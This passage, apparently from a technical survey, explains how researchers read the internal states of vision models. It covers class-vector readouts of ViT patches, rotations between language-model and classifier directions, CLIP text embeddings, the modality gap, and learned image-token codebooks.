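Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have C = 1,000 classes. Like a token vocabulary, the class list is part of the model's output and has items people understand, although the model itself only has class numbers and the names come from the dataset. The class list is also much smaller relative to the size of the model's states. A base-size ViT, whose states have 768 coordinates, has about 1.3 classes per coordinate, while Qwen3.5-9B has about 61 tokens per coordinate.

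### Reading patches with class vectors

The closest equivalent of the logit lens applies E to the summary token at an earlier layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which the right class first comes top. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied E to the patches as well, although the model never scores them. For patch i after layer b, they computed

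$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{C},$$

counting ranks from zero. A score of 1 means that the correct class beat the other 999, and a score of 0.75 means that 250 classes ranked above it. In the last layer, the correct class came first at 61% of patches in a ViT with 32-pixel patches, 67% in one with 16-pixel patches, and 73% in a larger model. Chance is 0.1%.

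The average score rose gradually through the layers, and it rose earlier at patches that showed the object. When the researchers blocked attention between patches in the 32-pixel model, the share with the correct class ranked first fell from 61% to 0.12%. Blocking the patches' attention to the summary token changed nothing. The patches therefore build up class information from one another rather than copying it from the summary token.

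By the last layer, 72% of the object's patches returned its class, but so did 56% of background patches. When Vilas and colleagues deleted the object's patches from the input, 39% of background patches still returned the right class, so some of the background result must come from the scenery. An empty savanna might be enough to produce "zebra", so a class name at a patch doesn't establish that the patch, or even the picture, shows that object.

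Attention layers make weaker changes than feed-forward layers, but their changes start earlier and spread over more patches. The feed-forward changes come mostly just before the last layer, which makes sense because anything a feed-forward network adds to the patches after the final attention step can't reach the summary token. The weights fit this account too, since Vilas and colleagues found feed-forward value vectors in deep layers that closely match individual class vectors, much like the word-promoting neurons that Geva and colleagues found in language models.

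They also trained linear probes on the same states. The probes identified the class more accurately in some inner layers, but their scores poorly predicted which patches the model's decision depended on. A measure based on E predicted this better, and the researchers used it to delete up to 60% of the patches without lowering accuracy. This measure also used gradients to estimate how much extra attention to a patch would help the correct class, so the comparison doesn't show that class vectors alone are better than a probe.

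### Classifiers whose patches score backwards

The training loss is computed only from the summary token. Patches in the last layer don't affect it, and earlier patches affect it only through attention, so training doesn't require a patch to represent "cat" along the "cat" row of E. Suppose each patch of a cat carries 3 units along that row, and attention passes them to the summary token. The model would make the same predictions if those patches carried −3 units and attention reversed the sign. A researcher who applied E to the patches would then find that "cat" scores lower on the cat than on the rest of the image.

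Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, prove a result of this kind for a one-layer toy transformer. The same optimal classifier can come with patch maps that pick out the object, maps that pick out the background, or maps that show almost no difference. They also checked 25 pretrained classifiers by comparing the true class's average score on the object's patches with its average on the background. A selection of the results:

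| Classifier | Pictures in which the object scores higher | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 4.1% | 78.9% |

The object scored higher in over 90% of pictures for 17 of the 25 models, and in under 15% for four of them. Vilas and colleagues studied standard ViTs of types that score 97 to 99% here, so their findings may not extend to other classifiers. You can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its map is reversed. Schaffer and colleagues trained small models on the same synthetic data and got different kinds of map by changing only the random starting point.

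Some ViTs have no summary token and average the patches instead. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the class weights then apply to each patch directly. If $e_c$ is the row for class c and there are N patches,

$$z_c = e_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_c \cdot x_i,$$

so each patch's score is exactly its share of the output. Even so, the averaging model in the study by Vilas and colleagues had the lowest rate of correct patches, at 52%. An average can be right when many of its terms are not, and training only rewards the average.

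### What a thousand labels leave out

Even when the patches agree with the output, the labels describe very little. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog but no colours or spatial relations, and few parts or textures. It includes "car wheel" but not "paw", and "velvet" but not "striped". When Veikherman and colleagues applied a language model's vocabulary to patches of a plate, they got "plate", "white" and "round". A readout using ImageNet classes could return "plate" but not "white" or "round". Classes also don't combine as tokens do, so an object outside the list can only appear as the listed objects it resembles.

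Image states may also contain more features at once than text states. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reconstructing one patch state in a CLIP image encoder took more than 500 active sparse autoencoder features. In GPT-2 small, 12 to 74 features per token give a reconstruction of comparable quality. Part of the gap may come from the size of the units, since this encoder divides a whole picture into about 50 positions, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Still, the gap suggests that one label, or even ten, would capture very little of what a patch state contains.

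### Rendering a state as a picture

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (*Decoding Vision Transformers*, 2025) consider class labels too limited to describe internal states and turn the states into pictures instead. They use Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator whose decoder draws a picture from the output of a CLIP image encoder. An earlier method, the Diffusion Lens, feeds an intermediate state directly to such a decoder. When applied to this CLIP encoder, it produced pictures that began to resemble the input at around layer 30 of 48, but the pictures were uninformative for most individual attention heads.

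Their *Diffusion Steering Lens* isolates what one head contributes directly to the output. The researchers run the encoder on the real picture and on random noise, and record the head's output in each run, x and x*. In the noise run, they replace the head's output with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

and hold every later attention head and feed-forward network at its output from the noise run, so that none of them can react to the change. The decoder then draws the result.

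Takatsuki and colleagues tested the drawings by removing heads. Removing a head whose drawing resembled the input usually changed the encoder's output more than removing others did, but sometimes it made little difference, perhaps because other heads compensated. In another test, they pasted a flower onto photographs, then removed the heads whose drawings showed a flower. This moved the output back towards that of the original photograph, almost as far as removing heads chosen by directly measuring the effect of each removal. Both tests used only eight ImageNet photographs.

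A drawing can show colour, texture and layout without anyone listing them in advance. But drawings can't be ranked or counted until they are described in words. In the flower test, the researchers did this by having a vision-language model answer yes or no for each drawing. The decoder also has to draw something, so some details may come from the decoder itself, and multiplying the difference by 100 may change what the head's output represents. The most important limitation for classifiers is that the method needs a decoder trained for their particular encoder, which an ordinary ImageNet model doesn't have.

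### One rotation from words to classes

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow tested whether the directions for ImageNet classes are arranged like the directions for words in language models. They used 23 language models and 19 ViTs that had learned only from pictures and class numbers. For a classifier, their Jacobian lens averages the effect of a small change in a patch on the summary token's final state, much as MC-Lens does for a language model's text positions:

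$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{sum}}^{L}}{\partial x_p^{l}}\right], \qquad v_c = J_l^\top e_c$$

This should also correct reversed patches. In the example above, the derivative's sign is reversed too, so $v_{\text{cat}}$ points away from the "cat" row and gives the −3 patches a positive score. Schaffer and colleagues tested only readouts without gradients, so nobody has confirmed this on the reversed models.

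Murphy and Brostow first compared language models with one another. In each model, they computed the cosine between every pair of J-lens vectors for 1,456 words, then measured how well the resulting tables agreed across model families, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (proportional). Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output matrices alone reached 0.64, so much of the agreement exists without the layers. With trained output matrices but random layers, agreement was 0.57, so about 0.21 of the late-layer figure depends on what the layers learned. A version of the measure that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates gave 0.91.

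If two models arrange their words alike, a rotation should carry one arrangement onto the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation R on words whose vectors they had in both models, $a_t$ and $b_t$, after centring each set:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_t \lVert R\,a_t - b_t \rVert^2$$

They then applied the rotation to words they had left out. In one test, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it into the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and added it to half of a picture that showed two dogs. Across such tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object only in that half 92% of the time. But Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which could account for the match.

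For the ImageNet classifiers, Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on about 585 class names and tested it on 120 others. They left out of the fit any close relatives of the test classes in WordNet, the dictionary of word relations on which ImageNet's classes are based. They added the rotated vector to every patch and measured how far the target's logit rose relative to the average of the other classes. They also ran the test in reverse, from the classifier into the language model.

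| Vector added | Language model to classifier | Classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated from the other model | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Carried over by the best linear map | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Rotated, with names shuffled during fitting | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Receiving model's own J-lens vector | 13.5 | 15.7 |

A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds by about 22, and the average effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models in both directions. The effect is still only 20 to 23% of what the receiving model's own vector achieves. When Murphy and Brostow used the linear map at a later layer of the classifier, the target's average rank improved from 495 to 94 out of 1,000, and the target reached the top five on just over 20% of pictures.

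### What the names supply

The classifier never learned the word "elephant", so the names that connect its class numbers to words come from the researchers. The harder question is why a rotation fitted on some names works for others. Suppose a held-out word's vector lies halfway between those of two fitted words, a and b. Then

$$R\left(\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b\right) = \tfrac12 Ra + \tfrac12 Rb,$$

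so the rotation puts the word halfway between the two corresponding classes. This raises the right class only if the classifier has a similar arrangement. Shuffling the names leaves both arrangements intact but pairs them wrongly, and the effect disappears. The fitted names therefore supply the labels, but they can't explain the success on held-out classes unless the two models also share some structure.

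Much of that structure is coarse. About two thirds of the rise in the target's logit also went to its siblings in WordNet, so a push towards one kind of bird is mostly a push towards birds in general. The target ranked above all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Classifiers and language models also agree on some finer structure. On a measure of shared nearest neighbours where chance is 0, they scored 0.245 for 161 class names, but only 0.068 when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the names within broad categories.

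Other comparisons of vision and language models have found similar results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after correcting for chance, vision and language models still agree on which items are close neighbours but agree much less on how the items are arranged overall. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that vision and language models agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do.

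The shared structure may also come partly from the labels. A classifier that never reads text still learns which photographs people give the same label. To test encoders trained without labels, Murphy and Brostow took 14 from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families and trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of each. The encoders' summary states scored 0.215 on shared neighbours with the language models, but their J-lens vectors scored only 0.140. When random layers replaced the trained ones, the J-lens vectors scored 0.174. So adding a labelled output to an already trained encoder isn't enough to organise its J-lens vectors in this way.

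The class directions also transfer no better than ordinary states. When Murphy and Brostow rotated average states for each concept instead of J-lens vectors, they recovered 26% of the receiving model's own effect in the classifier and 44% in the language model. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two kinds of model organise concepts similarly than that either computes with its output labels.

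A stricter test of the shared structure would withhold the class names and try to match class numbers to words using only the two sets of angles. Testing whether a classifier uses class directions as intermediate steps is harder, because J-lens vectors raise their own class's score by definition. The best evidence in language models came from swapping an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", which changed the answer. A classifier might detect stripes before it outputs "zebra", but its class list has no entry for stripes, so they can't be swapped in the same way. Training a classifier to label attributes as well as objects would make that experiment possible.

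## CLIP text embeddings as a word list for images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length. A researcher can therefore score a picture against any phrase, not just the fixed list of classes that an ImageNet classifier uses.

### How matching captions gives every phrase a vector

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. At each training step the model receives N = 32,768 pictures and their captions. If $a_{ij}$ is the cosine between the vectors of picture i and caption j, the probability that picture i belongs with its own caption is

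$$P_i = \frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{a_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_i.$$

The full loss averages this with the same quantity computed from captions to pictures. The model learns the temperature τ, which settles at about 0.01. At that value, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 is about 148 times ($e^5$) as probable as one with a cosine of 0.25.

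Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict each caption's words in order, which would have given it an output much like a language model's. This model learned to recognise ImageNet classes a third as fast as a simpler one that predicted the words without their order. Training the simpler model to match images with captions, instead of predicting words, made it learn four times as fast.

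To classify an image with CLIP, a researcher encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the single vector that the image encoder outputs. The phrase vectors serve as the rows of a classifier's weight matrix. Unlike the rows of $W_U$, they aren't a fixed list, because the researcher supplies the phrases. The text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, but uses it only for input text.

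### Why pictures and captions lie apart

The loss compares a picture's similarity to its own caption only with its similarity to other captions, so it doesn't require the picture's vector to lie near its caption's. Adding 0.2 to every cosine for a picture would leave $P_i$ unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves the output of a softmax unchanged. In practice, image and text vectors form two separate clusters, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*.

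Earlier work attributed the modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors, partly to untrained networks, which place their vectors in narrow cones, and partly to the contrastive loss, which keeps the cones apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) removed the first cause by giving two identical encoders the same starting weights, then trained them on differently distorted copies of handwritten digits. Each encoder's vectors, all of length 1, formed a cluster. The centres of the two clusters still moved 0.75 apart when the loss's temperature, τ, was 0.01, but were only 0.07 apart when τ was 0.09.

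Their explanation is that a low temperature makes the loss from a mistake large. If a wrong caption has a cosine of 0.40 with a picture and the right one has 0.30, the loss for that picture at a temperature of 0.01 is about (0.40 − 0.30)/0.01 = 10. Halving the range of all the cosines cuts the loss to 5 without correcting the mistake. As a result, the captions end up close together and far from the picture.

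Mager and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with several versions of the loss. One version replaces some of the mismatched picture–caption pairs with picture–picture and caption–caption pairs, so that the loss rises if the clusters move apart.

| Training | Distance between centres | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
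| Standard loss, τ raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Mixed pairs, 1% | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Mixed pairs, 50% | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

With the standard loss, a linear classifier could tell image vectors from text vectors 99.98% of the time. A small amount of mixing narrowed the gap and slightly improved classification, but accuracy was by far the worst when the gap was smallest. Narrowing the gap after training can also hurt performance, according to results reviewed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how well phrases describe pictures.

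### Labelling attention heads with sentences

CLIP's image encoder adds up the outputs of its layers, so a researcher can score each contribution to the final vector against text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for vision transformers. Leaving out normalisation, they write the image vector u as

$$u = \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + r, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

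Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state of patch i before layer l, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the summary token to patch i in head h, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ maps the state to what the head adds. The matrix P maps the result into the space that images and text share, and r is the sum of all other terms, mainly the outputs of the feed-forward networks. Summing c over patches gives one head's contribution, and summing it over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution. The dot product of either contribution with a phrase's vector measures how much that contribution raises the phrase's score.

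Doing this for each image patch produces a map of where a phrase applies. Maps made from class names separated objects from their backgrounds with 75.2% pixel accuracy, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods.

To label attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,498 short image descriptions, such as "an isosceles triangle". Their TextSpan algorithm takes a head's contributions on many pictures and finds the description whose vector points in the direction where those contributions vary most. It then removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's top labels were all shapes, and others specialised in colours, counts or places. Many heads had no clear theme; the labels for one included a police car, a picture taken in Laos and a remote alpine chalet.

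They replaced each head's contribution in the last four layers with the part that lies along its 60 chosen descriptions, and replaced everything else with averages. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%. This small drop is weak support for the labels, because each head of this model can write in at most 64 dimensions (16 heads share a state of 1,024 numbers), and 60 directions of almost any kind would cover most of those. The comparison with common English words and random vectors is more informative, because the descriptions beat both at every size tested, starting from ten per head.

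The list also reflects what the researchers expected to find. When they noticed a pattern such as colours or letters, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences of that kind, which made a head more likely to be assigned five matching labels.

A test on bird photographs gives some causal evidence for the labels. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds shown on land. Replacing the outputs of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to random sets of ten heads gave at best 57.7% across five sets. In a larger model, replacing the location heads' outputs raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

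These labels describe only what each head adds directly to the output. Replacing the direct contributions of all attention layers before the last four with their averages barely changed accuracy. These earlier layers affect the output by changing what later layers do, and their states aren't in the shared space, so text scores are of little use for interpreting them. A stripe detector in layer 5 could be essential for recognising zebras without adding anything directly to the score for "striped".

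*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels singular vectors of CLIP's weights with text, without running images through the model. However, its evaluation of the labels is lenient, because the judge is prompted to be imaginative and to accept symbolic or metaphorical links.

### Writing a picture as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead decompose the final image vector. Like J-space, SpLiCE uses sums of a few word vectors with non-negative weights. Its word list contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, with near-duplicates removed.

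SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the picture's vector and the average word vector from each word's vector, and rescales the results to length 1. Without this step, the modality gap would make it impossible to build an image vector from positive amounts of words. If z is the centred image vector and the columns of C are the centred word vectors, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

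$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

A larger λ leaves fewer words, usually between 5 and 20. The average image vector decomposes into words such as "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", which suit almost any photograph, so subtracting it removes little that is specific to any one picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses this kind of centring.

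Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt image vectors from 20 to 35 words each and classified the images using the rebuilt vectors. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on one standard set of object photographs, from 92% to 83% on another, and by at most one point on two more. But the rebuilt vectors weren't very close to the originals. Their cosine similarity was often no higher than that of vectors rebuilt from a list of 15,000 random vectors.

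The authors believe that the missing part is mostly noise unrelated to the picture's meaning. Their accuracy tests can't establish this, because a classifier needs only enough information to choose among class names. The number of dogs in a picture, or their positions, could be missing without affecting the score for "dog".

The words are still useful for auditing a set of pictures. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common words for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 pictures in that class and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

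A list of 10,000 words from another set of captions worked almost exactly as well as a LAION list of the same size, but lists of 5,000 words gave lower classification accuracy. A list written by a language model did significantly worse. Adding the ImageNet class names helped considerably on ImageNet, because phrases of one or two words can't easily name classes such as the red-breasted merganser.

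### Random words and random directions

Researchers often judge a list of phrases by how well a classifier performs with it. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can be misleading. An earlier method had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding GPT-3 descriptions to each class name, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the scores. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings such as "jmhj, !J#m".

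| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of that class | 58.56% |
| The same random selection of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

The improvement must come mostly from averaging over different wordings, not from the descriptions' meaning. Using only the best-matching description for each class lowered accuracy, when it should have helped if the meaning mattered. The class names stayed in place throughout, so the result doesn't cast doubt on them.

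*Concept bottleneck models* score a picture on a list of concepts, such as "yellow belly", and train a classifier that sees only those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the concepts with an equal number of random directions gives nearly the same accuracy. This is because scores along enough random directions determine the picture's vector. If the vectors lie in a space of m dimensions, m random directions are almost certain to be enough, and the classifier can learn to reverse the random projection.

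*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a better control, comparing the effect of removing the concepts that contribute most to a prediction with that of removing random ones that also contribute positively. On bird photographs, the full model was 76.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 7.6% without the top three concepts and to 27.2% without three random ones. This shows that the classifier relies on the concept scores, but not that the words describe the pictures, because a bottleneck made of random directions could pass the same test.

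### What a high score can mean

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested the descriptions directly in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They picked parts that belong to a class, such as a bird's beak, and compared CLIP's average scores for three sets of pictures: the class with the part visible, the class without it, and another class that lacks it.

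| Pictures | Part present | Part absent | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

Pictures without the part scored higher than pictures with it in 40 to 50% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. CLIP's score for a part therefore mostly reflects whether the part is typical of the object, so a reader who takes "beak" to mean that a beak is visible will often be wrong.

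Bhalla and colleagues cite evidence that models like CLIP represent a caption much like an unordered bag of words. If a caption's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "a red cube and a blue sphere" would have the same vector as "a blue cube and a red sphere". Training does little to teach CLIP the difference, because a batch of web captions seldom includes two that differ only in which colour goes with which object.

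Their test supports a weaker version of this. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. The best weights were each close to a half, but the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the actual one was about 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the actual vector's squared length unexplained. The combined vector is therefore only roughly an average, and the rest could include some information about the arrangement.

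CLIP's text embeddings represent negation weakly. The vectors for a word and for "not" plus that word had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. Both values are higher than the average cosine similarity between a picture and its true caption.

Abstract phrases also work less well than concrete ones. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that concrete words contribute more to CLIP's matches, and that how often words appear in the training data doesn't explain this. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites a test in which the right picture ranked first a fifth as often for conceptual queries as for caption-like ones. An open list can include "justice" or "not a dog", but the scores for such phrases may not be reliable.

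### Phrases for encoders that never saw text

An encoder trained only on pictures has no text vectors of its own, but it can borrow CLIP's. Text-to-concept, a method by Moayeri and colleagues that Bhalla and colleagues cite, runs the same pictures through both encoders and fits a linear map from one to the other:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\;\sum_x \lVert A f(x) + b - u(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the other encoder's vector for picture $x$, and $u(x)$ is CLIP's. Fitting $A$ and $b$ requires no captions. A phrase with vector $t$ then scores $t\cdot(Af(x)+b)$, so $A^\top t$ is the phrase's direction in the other encoder, which was trained without text. Murphy and Brostow's rotation from word vectors to class vectors has a similar purpose but uses class names instead of CLIP. They also rotated word vectors from a language model into the outputs of the CLIP text encoders that guide SDXL, an image generator,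 and this changed the object in the generated image.

A map fitted to CLIP will also copy CLIP's mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this effect with a related method, in which a scorer for each concept learns to reproduce CLIP's scores from another encoder's vectors. They used synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so the true concepts were known. The scorers identified concepts with only 56% accuracy, yet a classifier trained on their outputs named the objects correctly 99% of the time. When the scorers instead learned from the true labels with a random quarter changed to be wrong, their accuracy was 98%. Random errors largely cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as assigning "boat" to every picture of water, do not. Shapes on a white background are unlike most web photographs, so CLIP's errors may be less of a problem on ordinary pictures.

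*From What to How* (2025) labels a component without fitting any map. It collects the pictures that activate the component most, averages their CLIP vectors to get $\bar u$, and picks the phrase with the highest

$$s(t) = \cos(\bar u, t) - \cos(\bar u, t_{\text{empty}}),$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the vector for an empty prompt. The subtraction is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase wins, but a negative score reveals that even the best phrase fits worse than no text. The paper applies this to CLIP's own components, and it should work for any encoder because it needs only pictures. The label describes what those pictures have in common, which may include things the component ignores.

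Borrowed phrases may also combine less well in such encoders. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tested whether two words shown together, such as "input" and "sound", point to a third, "microphone", better than either alone. Of thirteen pretrained models, only a CLIP model showed a significant contribution from both words.

CLAP is a close equivalent for audio. It trains an audio encoder and a text encoder to match recordings with captions, so a researcher can score a recording against "a dog barking" or "heavy rain" in the same way. Mager and colleagues explain the modality gap in terms of the loss and the separate encoders, which aren't specific to images, so CLAP probably has a gap too. CLAP's captions mostly describe sounds rather than transcribe speech, so it is better suited to recognising that someone is talking than to finding out what they say.

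### CLIP and the four questions

Training compares CLIP's text vectors directly with its image vectors, so they are better justified as a readout for images than a vocabulary taken from a separate model. But CLIP has no built-in list of phrases to rank, and a phrase's rank depends on which other phrases the researcher includes.

The items are easy to understand because the researcher can write them as whole phrases rather than rely on token fragments such as "urs". Coverage is broad for objects, scenes, colours and styles, but poor for negation and for which property belongs to which object. Adding more phrases won't help if the text encoder gives different meanings nearly the same vector.

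There is little evidence that the image encoder computes with these directions. Bhalla and colleagues removed the words for glasses from SpLiCE's description of each face. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The edit was fairly specific, but it changed the image vector after the encoder had finished. Removing the location heads' direct contributions also changes the vector only at that point. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in a language model changed a state that later layers then used, which neither of these edits does.

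## Learned codebooks of image tokens

Unlike CLIP, some image generators have a built-in list of possible outputs. They generate an image one code at a time, scoring every entry in a fixed codebook at each step. These codes are discrete, like words, but don't have names.

### Encoding, replacing and decoding

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, 32 by 32 for ImageNet photographs. A quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from those entries.

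If a codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0) and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.6), the squared distances are 1.0, 0.2 and 5.2. The quantiser therefore stores the number 2, the position of the nearest entry. The decoder receives (1, 1) but does not receive the remainder, (−0.2, −0.4). Many audio systems use further codebooks to store such remainders.

VQGAN is a later version of this design, and the image generator LlamaGen, from *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), uses the same architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, give its training loss, which adds up to

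$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \lVert \mathrm{sg}(f)-z\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert f-\mathrm{sg}(z)\rVert^2.$$

Here x is the picture, $\hat x$ the decoder's copy, f the encoder's output and z the chosen entries. The perceptual term compares the two pictures using another network's features. The adversarial term comes from a network that learns to tell copies from real pictures. Training treats anything inside sg as a constant, so in the example the fourth term pulls entry 2 towards (0.8, 0.6) and the last term pulls the encoder's output towards (1, 1). Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder.

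Every term compares pictures or vectors, not words. The codebook entries needn't be learned. The image system in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses 196,560 vectors from the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and keeps them fixed throughout training. The encoder learns which vector to use for each patch.

### A score for every code

*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes Chameleon, a model from Meta that handles text and images with a single transformer and represents each image as 1,024 codes. Emu3 works similarly. A more recent model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), has 131,072 image codes, which follow the text tokens in its vocabulary. Each code represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so 17 bits replace the 6,144 bits of the raw colours.

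Li and colleagues built such a model from a language model by adding one row per code to both the input and the output matrix. With the new output rows, a logit lens over image codes is exactly defined. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction, whereas an ordinary vision-language model makes no predictions at image positions.

However, the prediction is for the next position. If the model generates the image row by row, the lens at one patch gives predictions for the patch to its right or, at the end of a row, for the leftmost patch of the next row.

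The predictions are also spread over many codes. Li and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a codebook of 16,384 entries. Its average loss when predicting a picture's codes from a caption was 6.264, equivalent to choosing among about 525 equally likely codes ($e^{6.264}$). When it predicted captions from pictures, the loss was 1.670, equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens. A list of the ten most likely tokens therefore summarizes this model's code predictions much less well than its word predictions, even at the last layer.

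*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) used the logit lens to test whether models represent other kinds of data in terms of their main language. The ideal test compares a word's score with that of an equivalent token in the original data type, but many multimodal models have no tokens for their non-text inputs. Chameleon has image tokens, so a researcher could check whether its middle layers score "cat" above the image tokens for a patch of fur.

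Other studies of generators that produce image codes use different tools. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) examined LlamaGen with attention maps and linear probes, and found that attention went mostly to neighbouring codes and the first token. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied generators that predict a whole grid of codes at a time, from coarse to fine, and called their interpretability "largely underexplored". They traced where text influences the picture most, then replaced the text input at those places with a neutral description. In the generator Infinity, this cut detections of nudity from 211 to 55 but clearly worsened general image quality. The experiment shows where a concept enters the picture, but it doesn't identify the codes that express the concept.

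### Why a code has no obvious name

To see what a code looks like, *LG-VQ* (2024) feeds a single codebook entry to the decoder. But in a real picture, a code's appearance also depends on the codes around it. The decoder in Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation, for example, is a 24-layer transformer, so any code can affect any patch.

*SemHiTok* (2025) measured how closely a code determines the pixels of its patch. Patches with the same VQGAN code varied only 9.5% less than patches in general, compared with 0.2% less for random groups. A code by itself is a weak description of its patch, although some of the remaining variation is probably fine detail that the decoder never recovers.

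Many codes are also near duplicates. In *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the codes of a picture with close neighbours from a VQGAN codebook. When they used roughly the twelfth-closest entry at every position, the error rose only from 0.076 to 0.104, and the picture looked almost the same. They then grouped similar codes and trained LlamaGen to predict the right group as well as the right code, which halved the training time needed to reach the same image quality.

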